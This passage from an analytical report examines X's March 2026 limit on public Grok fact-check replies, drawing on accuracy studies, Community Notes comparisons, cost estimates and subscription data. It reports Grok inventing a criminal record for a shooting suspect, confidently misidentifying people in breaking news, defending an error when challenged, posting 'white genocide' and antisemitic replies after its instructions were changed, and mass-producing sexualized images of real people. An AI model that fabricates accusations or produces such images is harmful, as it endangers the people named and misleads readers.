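This is only a rough guide, since paying users may cluster in some threads and avoid others. It suggests that most of the posts many people questioned still got an answer after the limit, while posts that only one or two people doubted lost most of their answers. The total number of answers could therefore fall by 80% while readers of the most popular posts noticed little change.

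About 57% of the requests that Mei and colleagues sampled were made in response to another reply rather than to the post that started the thread. If two people are arguing in the replies and only one subscribes, only the subscriber can ask Grok for support. The subscriber also chooses the question, and users sometimes steered Grok toward the answer they wanted. In one case, a user first had Grok explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to people named in a birthday book for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

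A free user can still reply to the subscriber or quote an outside source, but can't publicly ask Grok a fairer question. This puts them at a disadvantage when both sides rely on Grok to settle an argument, but it matters much less when the other side already considers Grok biased.

The limit may also have changed what people use Ask Grok for. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, debate made up 18.6% of requests from repeat users and 10.3% of those from one-time users, while verification made up 15% and 20.2%, respectively. If the people who pay are mostly those who tag Grok often, a subscribers-only feature would probably be used more for debate and less for verification. The evidence for this is weak, since repeat users were only slightly more likely to have a check mark.

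Few people would have seen most of the lost answers. In Mei and colleagues' sample, Grok's replies had a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts at the top of the same threads. Three-quarters of Grok's replies had no likes and 57% had no replies. The audience was small partly because people tagged Grok late, a median of 7.8 hours after a thread began in the autumn sample, when most readers had probably moved on. The people who tagged Grok also had far fewer followers than those who had started the threads.

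A small number of answers reached a large audience, which raised the average to 147 views, about seven times the median. Subscribers may have prompted more than their share of these answers, because X boosts their replies in threads. If so, the limit removed a smaller share of views than of answers. The loss to the public as a whole was probably modest, and the people who had asked Grok and those arguing with them bore most of it.

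### No count from after 12 March

No one appears to have published a comparison of how many tagging requests Grok received or answered in the weeks before and after the limit. Mei and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, and the requests in Wack and Warren's data end on 28 February 2026, 12 days before the change.

Indicator's tracker follows the posts that drew the most English fact-check requests to Grok, so it could show little sign of a large fall in requests on other posts. Mantzarlis announced it on 11 March 2026, the day before the limit took effect. It shows the number of requests for each post it covers, a typical Grok reply and any Community Notes, but it highlights only the most-questioned post of each day and doesn't give a total for X. The number of requests for that post depends heavily on the news, and subscribers are most likely to keep asking about the most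 popular posts.

ASL19 counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, a very narrow measure that does cover the right dates. Mentions rose from three on 27 February to 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March, and Grok had mentioned the service 560 times by the ceasefire on 8 April. This shows how quickly demand for fact-checks can rise when a war begins. ASL19 doesn't give separate totals for before and after 12 March, and even if it did, changing interest in the war would obscure any effect of the limit.

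The closest parallel is X's limit on image generation in January 2026. The New York Times (2026) used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and counted more than 4.4 million images posted publicly by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before a series of posts by Musk set off the surge. The number fell significantly once X restricted image generation to paying users. Part of that fall may have been the craze fading, and X soon added further restrictions. Text requests may respond differently to a limit, since they were part of everyday use and had no comparable surge.

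A similar count for Ask Grok should be possible. Mei and colleagues got their daily totals from X's API with simple searches for posts that mention "@grok" and for replies from Grok's account. Anyone repeating this would have to separate answers from subscription notices, because Grok's account posts both as replies. Otherwise, the total could stay the same even if most of the replies were subscription notices.

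## What Grok's public replies were worth as fact-checks

Free users who could no longer type "@grok is this true?" under a post lost a quick answer that was probably right more often than wrong. But Grok usually named no source, and it made some of its worst mistakes in the first hours of big news stories, when many people wanted a check. Two large studies measure its overall record, one covering 2025 and the other the last two months before the limit. The evidence on the worst mistakes comes mostly from journalists' and fact-checkers' reports on particular replies, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes were.

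### How Grok compared with professional fact-checkers

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, an early count of almost 1.4 million requests included 447,083 that asked Grok "is this true?" Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

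People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Both groups asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers or crowds of ordinary raters also found that Republican posts were more often inaccurate, so Grok's verdicts don't seem to have favored the side that used it most.

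To judge the answers, the team hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the same posts. The results changed as the team revised its paper. Wack and Warren give the figures from the fifth version, which has two more authors and is titled *Fact-checking using AI*.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
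| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The number of requests fell by 7% between the two versions, although both cover the same months, so the team probably changed its rules for what counts as a request. According to Wack and Warren, the team left out roughly 5% of answers as humorous. If that step was new, it could explain most of the drop.

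The earlier sample had only 100 posts, few enough that chance can easily move a result by several percentage points. In the later sample, which is nearly twice as large, Grok's agreement score was a little higher and the fact-checkers' was lower, which cut the gap from 9.5 points to 1.4. The February version reported that Grok's agreement was significantly lower than the fact-checkers', but the newer figures give little reason to think that Grok-3, the model tested, agreed with a professional much less often than another professional would have.

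The 57.9% figure measures how often Grok agreed with fact-checkers, not how often it was right. Posts were rated true, uncertain or false, and if Grok rated a post false, it counted as a disagreement whether the fact-checker rated it uncertain or true. The fact-checkers also disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten, so no bot could have matched all of them.

A bot's rate of agreement with fact-checkers can be well below its accuracy. Suppose each post has one correct label out of three, and each fact-checker picks it 75% of the time, with independent mistakes split evenly between the other two labels. Two fact-checkers would then agree on about 59% of posts, as they did in the study. A bot that was always right would agree with any one of them only 75% of the time, and a bot that agreed with them 57.9% of the time would be right on about 73% of posts. Some real posts have no clear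 answer, and bots and fact-checkers may rely on the same mistaken source, so 73% isn't an estimate of Grok's accuracy either. But the real figure could well be far above 57.9%.

The result is also limited because the sample contains only posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered, and because xAI had already released a newer model, Grok 4, in July 2025. The February version also tested Grok through xAI's API, which developers use to access its models. Through the API, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, and more often than the bot in public threads did.

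*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes results from the first version of the preprint, which the team posted in December 2025. Grok and Perplexity largely agreed with Community Notes about which posts were misleading, but they judged 21% to 28% of those posts to be true. This error is more serious than answering "uncertain," which still gives readers a reason to doubt a false claim. Readers who are told the claim is true may pass it on with more confidence.

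In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, with effects about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Everyone in a public thread can see that a reply is Grok's, so its effect there probably depended on the reader's politics.

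### Grok's verdicts in January and February 2026

Wack and Warren's data come closest to showing what free users were getting just before the limit. Their main analysis covers 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts that had started a thread and were still online in August 2026. They used a small version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort Grok's answers by verdict.

Grok had answered at least one request on 24,439 of these posts. It judged 40.0% of them true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Of the posts it judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Counting each request instead of each post lowers that share to 46.9%, because more people asked about the posts that Grok judged false.

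Two people checked Claude's sorting of 100 answers. When Claude and either checker both labeled an answer true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time. They disagreed more about which answers were mixed, a label Claude used more often than the checkers did.

None of this shows whether Grok's verdicts were correct. Grok could have called about half of the posts true by guessing at random. To test for something like that, Wack and Warren gave Perplexity's search model 600 of the cases, 200 each from Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, without showing it Grok's answers.

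| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Perplexity: mixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 33 |

Leaving out the last column, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, which rules out random guessing. Perplexity also found most of the claims that Grok rated "mixed" to be accurate, which suggests that Grok was sometimes too cautious.

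These rates look much better than the 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers, but they measure something easier. Perplexity judged only a post's central claim and ignored smaller inaccuracies, and the rates leave out every case it couldn't settle. Two models that search the same web can also make the same mistake, which would count as agreement here. For posts with pictures or videos, Perplexity saw only the text and a note that something was attached, so it couldn't tell whether Grok had missed a fake.

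Wack and Warren's check and an earlier study found fairly similar rates of direct contradiction between Grok and Perplexity. In the February version of their preprint, Renault and colleagues found that one bot said true and the other false on 13.6% of the posts both had rated. In Wack and Warren's sample, Perplexity contradicted 14% of Grok's true verdicts and 18% of its false ones, or about 12% of all the posts Grok answered, given how often it used each verdict. Renault and colleagues also found that the bots agreed on only 52.6% of posts, which seems to conflict with Wack and Warren's result, but most of that difference comes from how each study treats uncertain answers.

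Grok often gave users little help in checking its verdicts. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no basis.

Grok's answers could be much more useful when they named a source. ASL19 describes disputes over footage from a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, where a missile killed 160 children and five staff members on 28 February 2026. Some posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, ASL19's own service, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings when users asked, so readers could look up the original check. ASL19 studied only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its examples don't show how often Grok found good sources. It also reports that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

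### Speed and coverage compared with Community Notes

Community Notes is the other way to get a public fact-check on X. Volunteers write notes, and others rate them. X displays a note under a post only if enough raters who have disagreed in the past find it helpful. This guards against one political side voting its own notes through, but it is slow and blocks most notes. X displays only about 10% of them, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

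Grok covered far more of the posts that people questioned than Community Notes did. Wack and Warren found that 15.6% of these posts had received a note of any kind by October 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Grok had given about 30 answers for each post with a displayed note. The comparison somewhat favors Grok because the researchers chose posts on which someone had already tagged it, but each post had been available for notes for at least seven months.

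Less popular posts had almost no chance of a displayed note. The table divides the questioned posts into five equal groups by number of likes.

| Group | Median likes | Had any note | Had a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least liked | 161 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Second | 1,400 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Third | 4,394 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Fourth | 11,151 | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Most liked | 36,039 | 34.4% | 6.2% |

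After the March limit, posts that only one or two people doubted probably lost most of their Grok answers. If those were mainly the less popular posts, which seems likely, Community Notes could hardly replace the answers.

Grok was also faster. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's data that eventually had a displayed note, the first one typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Only 5.7% had one before that request. Volunteers often noticed the same posts at about the same time as the people asking Grok. The median first note was written half an hour after the first request, so most of the delay came between writing a note and displaying one.

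Bobek and colleagues found that requests to Grok had a bigger lead over Community Notes in the spring of 2025. Requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after it was published, while the first displayed note took 21 hours. Someone had tagged Grok first on 85.7% of the posts that got a displayed note. But six hours is long enough for a false claim to spread widely.

Grok could also confirm that a post was true, which Community Notes can't do publicly. Volunteers may write a note saying that a post isn't misleading, but X's rules bar such notes from appearing under the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's data, more than a quarter of all the notes, and other raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. Professional fact-checkers also seldom confirm that claims are true. Only about 8% of the verdicts that Wack and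 Warren counted from 39 organizations were "true".

Confirmations can be as useful as corrections. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental papers in which people were worse at recognizing true news than false news. A correct confirmation helps a user who suspects that an accurate post is fake. If Grok's verdicts were mostly sound, about half of the verdicts that free users lost were correct confirmations.

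A displayed Community Note sits under the post, where every reader can see it, while a typical Grok reply had a few dozen views. Columbia Journalism Review cites research showing that posts with a visible note get fewer reposts and likes. A note must also pass review by people with different views before it is displayed, whereas Grok's answers appear without review.

X displayed notes on about 800 of the posts that Grok judged true or false. Grok judged 152 of them true, or about one in five, and the rest false. That share is close to the 21% to 28% in the first version of the Renault preprint, but not all 152 verdicts were errors. Claude classed 57% of the notes on those posts as saying that the central claim was false. In most of the others, the writers accepted the facts but objected to the framing, missing context or a detail.

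Grok's answers don't seem to have led to more Community Notes on the same posts. Bobek and colleagues compared 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, taking into account popularity, topic and other features. The number of Grok requests on a post did not significantly predict whether anyone requested a note or whether a helpful one appeared. But posts that people asked Grok to verify were 3.7 times as likely to get a helpful note, probably because both systems attract people who doubt the same claims.

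Grok may still have drawn people away from Community Notes across X. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before tagging began to project what participation would have been without it. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection. This is compatible with the findings of Bobek and colleagues, who compared posts with each other and could miss a decline that affected all of them. But three months is a short time in which to judge a trend, and other changes at X could have contributed.

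If Grok replaced some volunteer work on Community Notes, the March limit could have sent a few people back to it. Community Notes was also turning to AI. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X lets outside developers run these programs, but people still rate the notes before X displays them.

That review makes AI-written notes different from Grok's replies. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. On average, raters across the political spectrum preferred its notes to human ones, and their comments suggest they found the language more neutral and the sources better. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts, partly because the AI notes came later and collected fewer ratings. The AI writer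 could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so a free user who is alone in doubting a post can't count on getting a note this way.

### Errors on breaking news

Most of Grok's best-known failures came soon after an attack or a killing, when X fills with rumors, old videos and guesses about who was involved. Reliable reports are still scarce then, so Grok's search may return the same rumors that users want it to check. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher, told Glauser that AI can do well on often-repeated myths but lacks an existing body of information about current events.

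One of the clearest examples of Grok getting facts wrong came after the shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. Grok repeatedly misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, who had wrested a gun from one of the attackers, and falsely claimed that one of the victims had staged his injuries, according to the AFP report in The Star, *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). Grok also gave contradictory accounts of the event, according to the OECD's incident record, *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025).

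False information about al Ahmed was easy to find at the time. Indicator traced one claim, that the man in the video was an IT specialist named Edward Crabtree, to a new, nearly empty website whose name resembled that of a real Australian news outlet. A search tool that doesn't screen its sources carefully can treat such a page as a news report.

Mantzarlis includes the killing of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents shot in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026, in a list of events about which Grok had "confidently spread misinformation", but the list gives no details of Grok's error. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media posts misidentify Alex Pretti shooter as Evan Kilgore*, found that X users had wrongly identified a man who was at home in Ohio as one of the agents. The fact-check gives no sign that Grok repeated the claim.

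Mantzarlis's list also includes the US strikes on Iran, which began less than two weeks before the limit. During the previous war there, in June 2025, false posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the public accounts of both Grok and Perplexity had wrongly confirmed the claim. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the material circulating then, including AI-made footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures from other wars.

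War was a common subject of fact-check requests even before the strikes of February 2026. It was the largest named topic in Wack and Warren's data, with 4,530 of the 29,294 posts. Only about 5% of the answered requests on all topics asked whether a picture or video was real, so the overall agreement rates are weak evidence of how well Grok identifies fake ones.

Grok could also stick to a mistake when challenged. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, Grok told a user that Kirk would survive. When another user objected that Kirk had been shot through the neck, Grok replied that the video was a meme with edited effects, Futurism reported. Grok later began correcting itself. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that Grok also repeated the name of a Canadian man whom X users had wrongly identified as the shooter.

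Most of Grok's answers reached few people, and presumably so did most of its mistakes, but screenshots can spread a reply much further. In June 2025, Grok invented a criminal record for Wess Roley, the suspect in the shooting of firefighters in Idaho, including an arrest for attacking a woman with a knife. PolitiFact's *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* reports that these details went viral after a user posted screenshots of the reply. View counts for Grok's own posts don't include views of such screenshots.

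The "white genocide" replies of May 2025 had a different cause, which xAI called an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. No difficult question had led Grok to the subject, so the replies were a failure of control over the bot. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that AI assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions (AFP report in The Sun Malaysia). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links the antisemitic replies of July 2025 to a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

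Errors of this kind are rare, but one bad line in Grok's instructions can affect every thread in which someone tags it, whereas a bad Community Note misleads the readers of one post. Both episodes date from 2025, so they point to a risk in the design but don't measure Grok's quality in March 2026.

### Lost checks and avoided errors

X restricted replies by users' subscription plan rather than by how hard their questions were, so it removed good answers along with bad ones. To some extent, the restriction both took a fast check away from most of the people who used it and spared people Grok's confident mistakes.

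A rough count suggests that good replies were much more common than bad ones. A strict limit would have blocked about 45,000 requests a week that used the usual wordings. Wack and Warren were able to find a reply from Grok for 75% of such requests, and about 78% of the replies in their main sample gave a true or false verdict. Free users would therefore have lost about 26,000 clear verdicts a week. If the results of the Perplexity check held for all of these verdicts, Perplexity would have agreed with about 21,000 and contradicted nearly 5,000.

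This probably makes Grok look too good, because mistakes that both models made are counted as correct. The count also gives every answer equal weight, although confirming a sports statistic does only a little good and naming the wrong man as a killer could put him in danger. Still, wrong verdicts would outnumber right ones only if Grok were much less accurate than either study suggests.

The limit may have done least to prevent the mistakes that attracted the most attention, because subscribers could still get Grok to reply to most popular posts. Grok could still publicly misidentify someone in a viral video after 12 March. The errors that disappeared were mostly in small threads, where few people would have seen them.

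Free users could also still ask Grok to check a claim privately, though this was somewhat less convenient. No one has published a direct comparison of the private and public answers, but the better results from xAI's API suggest that private answers needn't be worse.

Private chatbots make similar mistakes. When NewsGuard put the false claim about Chinese cargo planes to 11 leading chatbots, six repeated it as fact, as Grok's public account had. A later audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time on average. Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which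 did "surprisingly well". The tests used different claims and tools, so they don't show how much Grok improved.

Moving a question from a thread to a private chat therefore does little to protect the person asking from a wrong answer. It mainly protects other people in the thread, who no longer see the answer unless the person asking copies it there. But those people, including whoever posted the false claim, also miss correct answers.

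Publicly tagging Grok may also have protected people from personal attacks when they corrected misinformation. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn personal attacks, compared with none of those made through Grok.

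The study's method probably exaggerates that difference. A correction needed at least one reply to be included, and Grok's own answer could count, so some of the Grok corrections may have had no human reply. The Grok group also included people who only asked whether a claim was true, which is milder than telling someone they are wrong. Tagging Grok may well have reduced attacks, but this study can't show by how much. A private chat offers no such protection, because a user who wants to correct someone still has to post the answer under their own name.

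The effect of the limit also depends on which version X applied. The fixed rule in the March notice blocked easy and hard questions alike. If X later limited free users only at busy times, and if big news stories caused many of those times, free users would have kept most checks on ordinary claims and lost a larger share of checks on breaking news, where Grok was least reliable. The later rule would then have prevented more errors than the March rule for each good answer it blocked, even if X chose it only to save computing power.

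## Why X limited the feature: the explanations and their evidence

Neither X nor xAI appears to have given a public reason for the March limit, and the subscription notice didn't mention one. Gogoi credits X with a "commitment to delivering cutting-edge technology" but doesn't attribute this to anyone at the company. Pluboard sees the limit as part of a broader push to make money from AI tools, and Landymore suggests several possible motives, but both were interpreting events from outside. The best evidence on motive comes from how the companies treated other Grok features, from SpaceX's accounts, and from rough estimates of what free answers cost.

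### Computing cost and capacity

Every answer uses computing power, whether or not the person asking pays. The closest thing to an official explanation based on computing power concerns Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and short videos. About a week after X limited Ask Grok, free users began to find that Grok Imagine no longer worked without a subscription. Calcalist's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* quotes complaints from 20 March, and Reddit users reported that even new accounts were immediately asked to upgrade. Four days later, LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) attributed the change to rising demand and reported that an xAI employee had confirmed it.

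It isn't clear whether the employee gave user growth as the reason. LatestLY relied on a post by X Daily News, an account that covers changes to X. The post gave "user growth" as the reason in its own words, and quoted the employee only on how long the tool would remain paid-only ("in the near term"). X Daily News may have been paraphrasing the employee, or it may have inferred the reason.

Demand for Grok was growing. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors dated 3 June, 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March, up 31% from 89 million at the end of December.

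In March, subscribers on Reddit reported that their Grok Imagine quotas had also been cut by up to 80%, to about ten videos every eight hours, and some threatened to cancel. xAI was probably short of computing power for images and video, since a company that only wanted to sell more subscriptions would have had little reason to make them worse. Some Reddit users instead blamed lawsuits and abuse of the tool, which could explain blocking free users but not cutting subscribers' quotas.

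Short text answers are a much smaller burden. Free users lost an estimated 1.8 million answers a week, or about three a second. If each of Grok's 117 million monthly users had used it only once a month, total use would have been about 27 million a week, and the restriction would have cut it by about 7%. The real cut was probably far smaller, since many people use a chatbot more than once a month.

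xAI also soon had computing power to rent out. Social Media Today (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to xAI's Colossus data centers. The deal makes a severe, lasting shortage less likely, though it doesn't rule out a temporary one in March. It also means that the chips answering free users could have been earning money elsewhere.

Musk has complained about computing costs, but not in connection with Ask Grok. He spoke of costly chips in August 2025, when Grok 4 opened to free users. On 1 November 2026, he told a customer who had used up a weekly allowance four days early that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes other customers who reached their limits unusually fast that week, including one who went from 56% to 100% of the allowance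 in an hour. Some were angry that the company had cut their limits without warning.

Grok Bot's cost is weak evidence of Ask Grok's, because Grok Bot's agents can work on a task for a long time, while a tag leads to one short reply. TechSpot cites an analysis of a rival product, ChatGPT Pro, in which full use of a $200 subscription could amount to the equivalent of $14,000 in API charges. Grok Bot's paying weekly users had also doubled in a month, to 800,000 in early October. Musk's remark makes it more believable that the company would restrict a product because of its cost, but he made it almost eight months after the Ask Grok limit and gave no figures.

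### An estimate of what the free answers cost

xAI hasn't published the cost of answering a tag, but its API prices allow a rough estimate. It charges developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- **Number of answers:** 1.8 million a week to free users, based on traffic in the autumn of 2025.
- **Length:** 750 characters, the maximum in xAI's 2025 instructions, or about 190 tokens.
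- **Reasoning:** about 810 more tokens that the model writes before its answer and users don't see, for a total output of 1,000 tokens.
- **Input:** 10,000 tokens of instructions, earlier posts and search results.
- **Price:** $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the list prices for Grok 4 when xAI released it in July 2025.
- **Search:** half a cent per answer.

The input then costs 3 cents, the output 1.5 cents and the search 0.5 cents, for a total of 5 cents per answer. At that price, free users' answers cost $90,000 a week, or about $4.7 million a year.

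The amounts of reasoning and input and the price of a search are guesses. X may also have been running a cheaper model than Grok 4, or one that did much more work per answer, so the table includes costs of one-tenth and ten times the estimate. It compares each cost with the price of the old $8 Premium plan and with the $6.355 billion that SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and X, lost on its operations in 2025.

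| Cost per answer | Cost per week | Cost per year | $8 subscriptions needed to cover it | Share of 2025 operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | $9,000 | $0.5 million | 4,900 | 0.007% |
| 5 cents | $90,000 | $4.7 million | 49,000 | 0.07% |
| 50 cents | $900,000 | $47 million | 490,000 | 0.7% |

Even the highest of these costs is less than 1% of the loss. Free answers would have had to cost almost $7 each to account for a tenth of it. Doubling the traffic would make little difference to the comparison.

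Most of the loss came from developing AI. In 2025, the AI segment spent $5.064 billion on research and development, mainly to train Grok. Its cost of revenue, which includes running its services, was $2.178 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, research and development spending was $1.471 billion higher than a year earlier, while cost of revenue rose by $5 million. Within cost of revenue, a fall in one accounting charge offset higher payments to creators and payment processors, so the cost of running the services can't have risen much.

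List prices probably include a profit margin, which would make xAI's actual cost lower than the estimate. But if the chips were fully occupied, the price another customer would have paid better measures what xAI gave up. Either way, the limit could barely improve xAI's overall finances. It could still have reduced the load at the busiest hours, and a manager responsible for Grok's running costs might well care about $5 million a year.

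### Subscription income

At 5 cents per answer, X needed about 49,000 new Premium subscribers to cover the cost of the free answers, not counting payment fees or the cost of answering those subscribers. That looks achievable, since up to about 445,000 people without a check mark had been tagging Grok on a typical day.

X had good reason to want more subscribers. Fewer than 1% of its roughly 550 million monthly users had a paid plan, and SpaceX told investors it was "focused on converting a greater portion" of users into paying subscribers. SpaceX also planned to build Grok further into X, partly to make paid features easier to take up.

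Advertising revenue was less dependable than subscription revenue. X sold $1.8 billion of ads in 2025, according to Social Media Today, whereas Twitter took in $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from ads. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising revenue in SpaceX's AI segment was $100 million lower than a year earlier, which SpaceX blamed on a rebuild of its ad platform. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million over the same period.

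X also charged more for a feature that needed little AI. Two weeks after the Ask Grok limit, MacRumors reported that X had moved X Pro, a dashboard for following several timelines at once, into the $40 Premium+ plan without notice. The cost of running Grok can't explain that change, so X may have wanted more subscription income.

Ask Grok was well suited to selling subscriptions because free users saw the offer when they wanted an answer. But occasional users had little reason to pay, and X risked losing free publicity because, as Landymore points out, tagging probably introduced many people to Grok.

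SpaceX's subscriber counts from either side of the change don't show whether it worked.

| Paid plans | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X plans (Basic, Premium and Premium+) | 4.1 million | 4.4 million |
| SuperGrok plans | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Total, as SpaceX rounds it | 4.9 million | 6.3 million |

The number of people paying for X rose by about 300,000, or 7%, but the limit applied during only the last 20 days of the quarter. Some of the new subscribers may have joined because of the January limit on images. SuperGrok gained about a million subscribers, although the March notice didn't offer it as a way to get Ask Grok back. The March figure for SuperGrok also includes SuperGrok Lite, a plan that SpaceX doesn't list for December.

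Even if all 300,000 new X subscribers had joined for Ask Grok and paid $8 a month, they would have brought in about $29 million a year. That is six times the estimated cost of the free answers, but less than half a percent of the 2025 loss.

SpaceX doesn't appear to have published a subscriber count for any date after 31 March, and its later revenue figures cover too many other businesses to substitute for one. A few million dollars from people who subscribed to tag Grok would be too small to notice in these totals. The AI segment's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter to $2.56 billion in the second, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 2026* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, quotes a summary that attributes the rise mainly to new cloud computing contracts, with subscriptions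 to Grok and X also contributing. Revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) mentions computing leases and the purchase of Cursor among the causes.

Subscription income is still the best-supported motive for a fixed limit like the one in the March notice. It matches what SpaceX told investors and how X treated X Pro, and it would make sense even if free answers were cheap to provide. A shortage of computing power better explains the looser rule that Wack and Warren described in October, which turned free users away only when demand was high. X may have had both motives in March, or it may have set the limit to sell subscriptions and relaxed it when too few people subscribed.

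### Control of harmful output

X had already used a subscription limit in response to a scandal. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking Grok to edit photos of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual scenes. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of images from Grok's account and found that 85% were sexualized, or about 6,700 an hour. Five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

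On Friday 9 January 2026, Grok began replying to free users that only subscribers could generate and edit images. The limit applied to requests made by tagging Grok, but free users could still use other ways to do this, and xAI didn't end free access to Grok Imagine until March. X told Fortune that it was looking into the new restrictions, while xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

The limit may have had a safety purpose. Subscribers have payment details on file, which might help the authorities identify someone who used Grok to break the law. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought this inadequate. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, said that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that identifying offenders helps only after Grok has made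 the image, and that the limit did not change the model itself.

A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims because it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, called it "a money grab". People had used Grok to make explicit images of her, including some that she said showed her as a minor, and many of the accounts responsible already had check marks. St. Clair also said she lost her own check mark after speaking out, without notice or a refund of the $8 fee.

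Pressure on X was growing in several countries. The day before the limit, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. India, Malaysia and France had opened inquiries, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was open to banning X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

Grok posted far fewer images after the limit, and a news report republished by LexisNexis (2026) describes a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes. Soon afterwards, on 14 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block applied to all users on X, including subscribers. This addressed the main objection to the earlier limit,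 that paying users could still make such images.

The January limit shows that X was willing to use a subscription rule to reduce harmful output, and Landymore raises the possibility that Musk was doing the same with text in March. But a limit on text answers could do little more to reduce abusive images, except perhaps by stopping free users from disguising image requests to get past X's checks. X already let only subscribers request images by tagging Grok, and xAI had announced a block on the edits that caused the scandal. Pluboard and Gogoi call the January limit temporary, but neither reports that X had lifted it.

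The restriction could reduce harmful text, such as the criminal record that Grok invented for a shooting suspect. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that Grok's sexualized images raised unusual questions because the platform itself was producing them. Similar questions could apply to false accusations that Grok writes, and a strict limit would have prevented some of those accusations.

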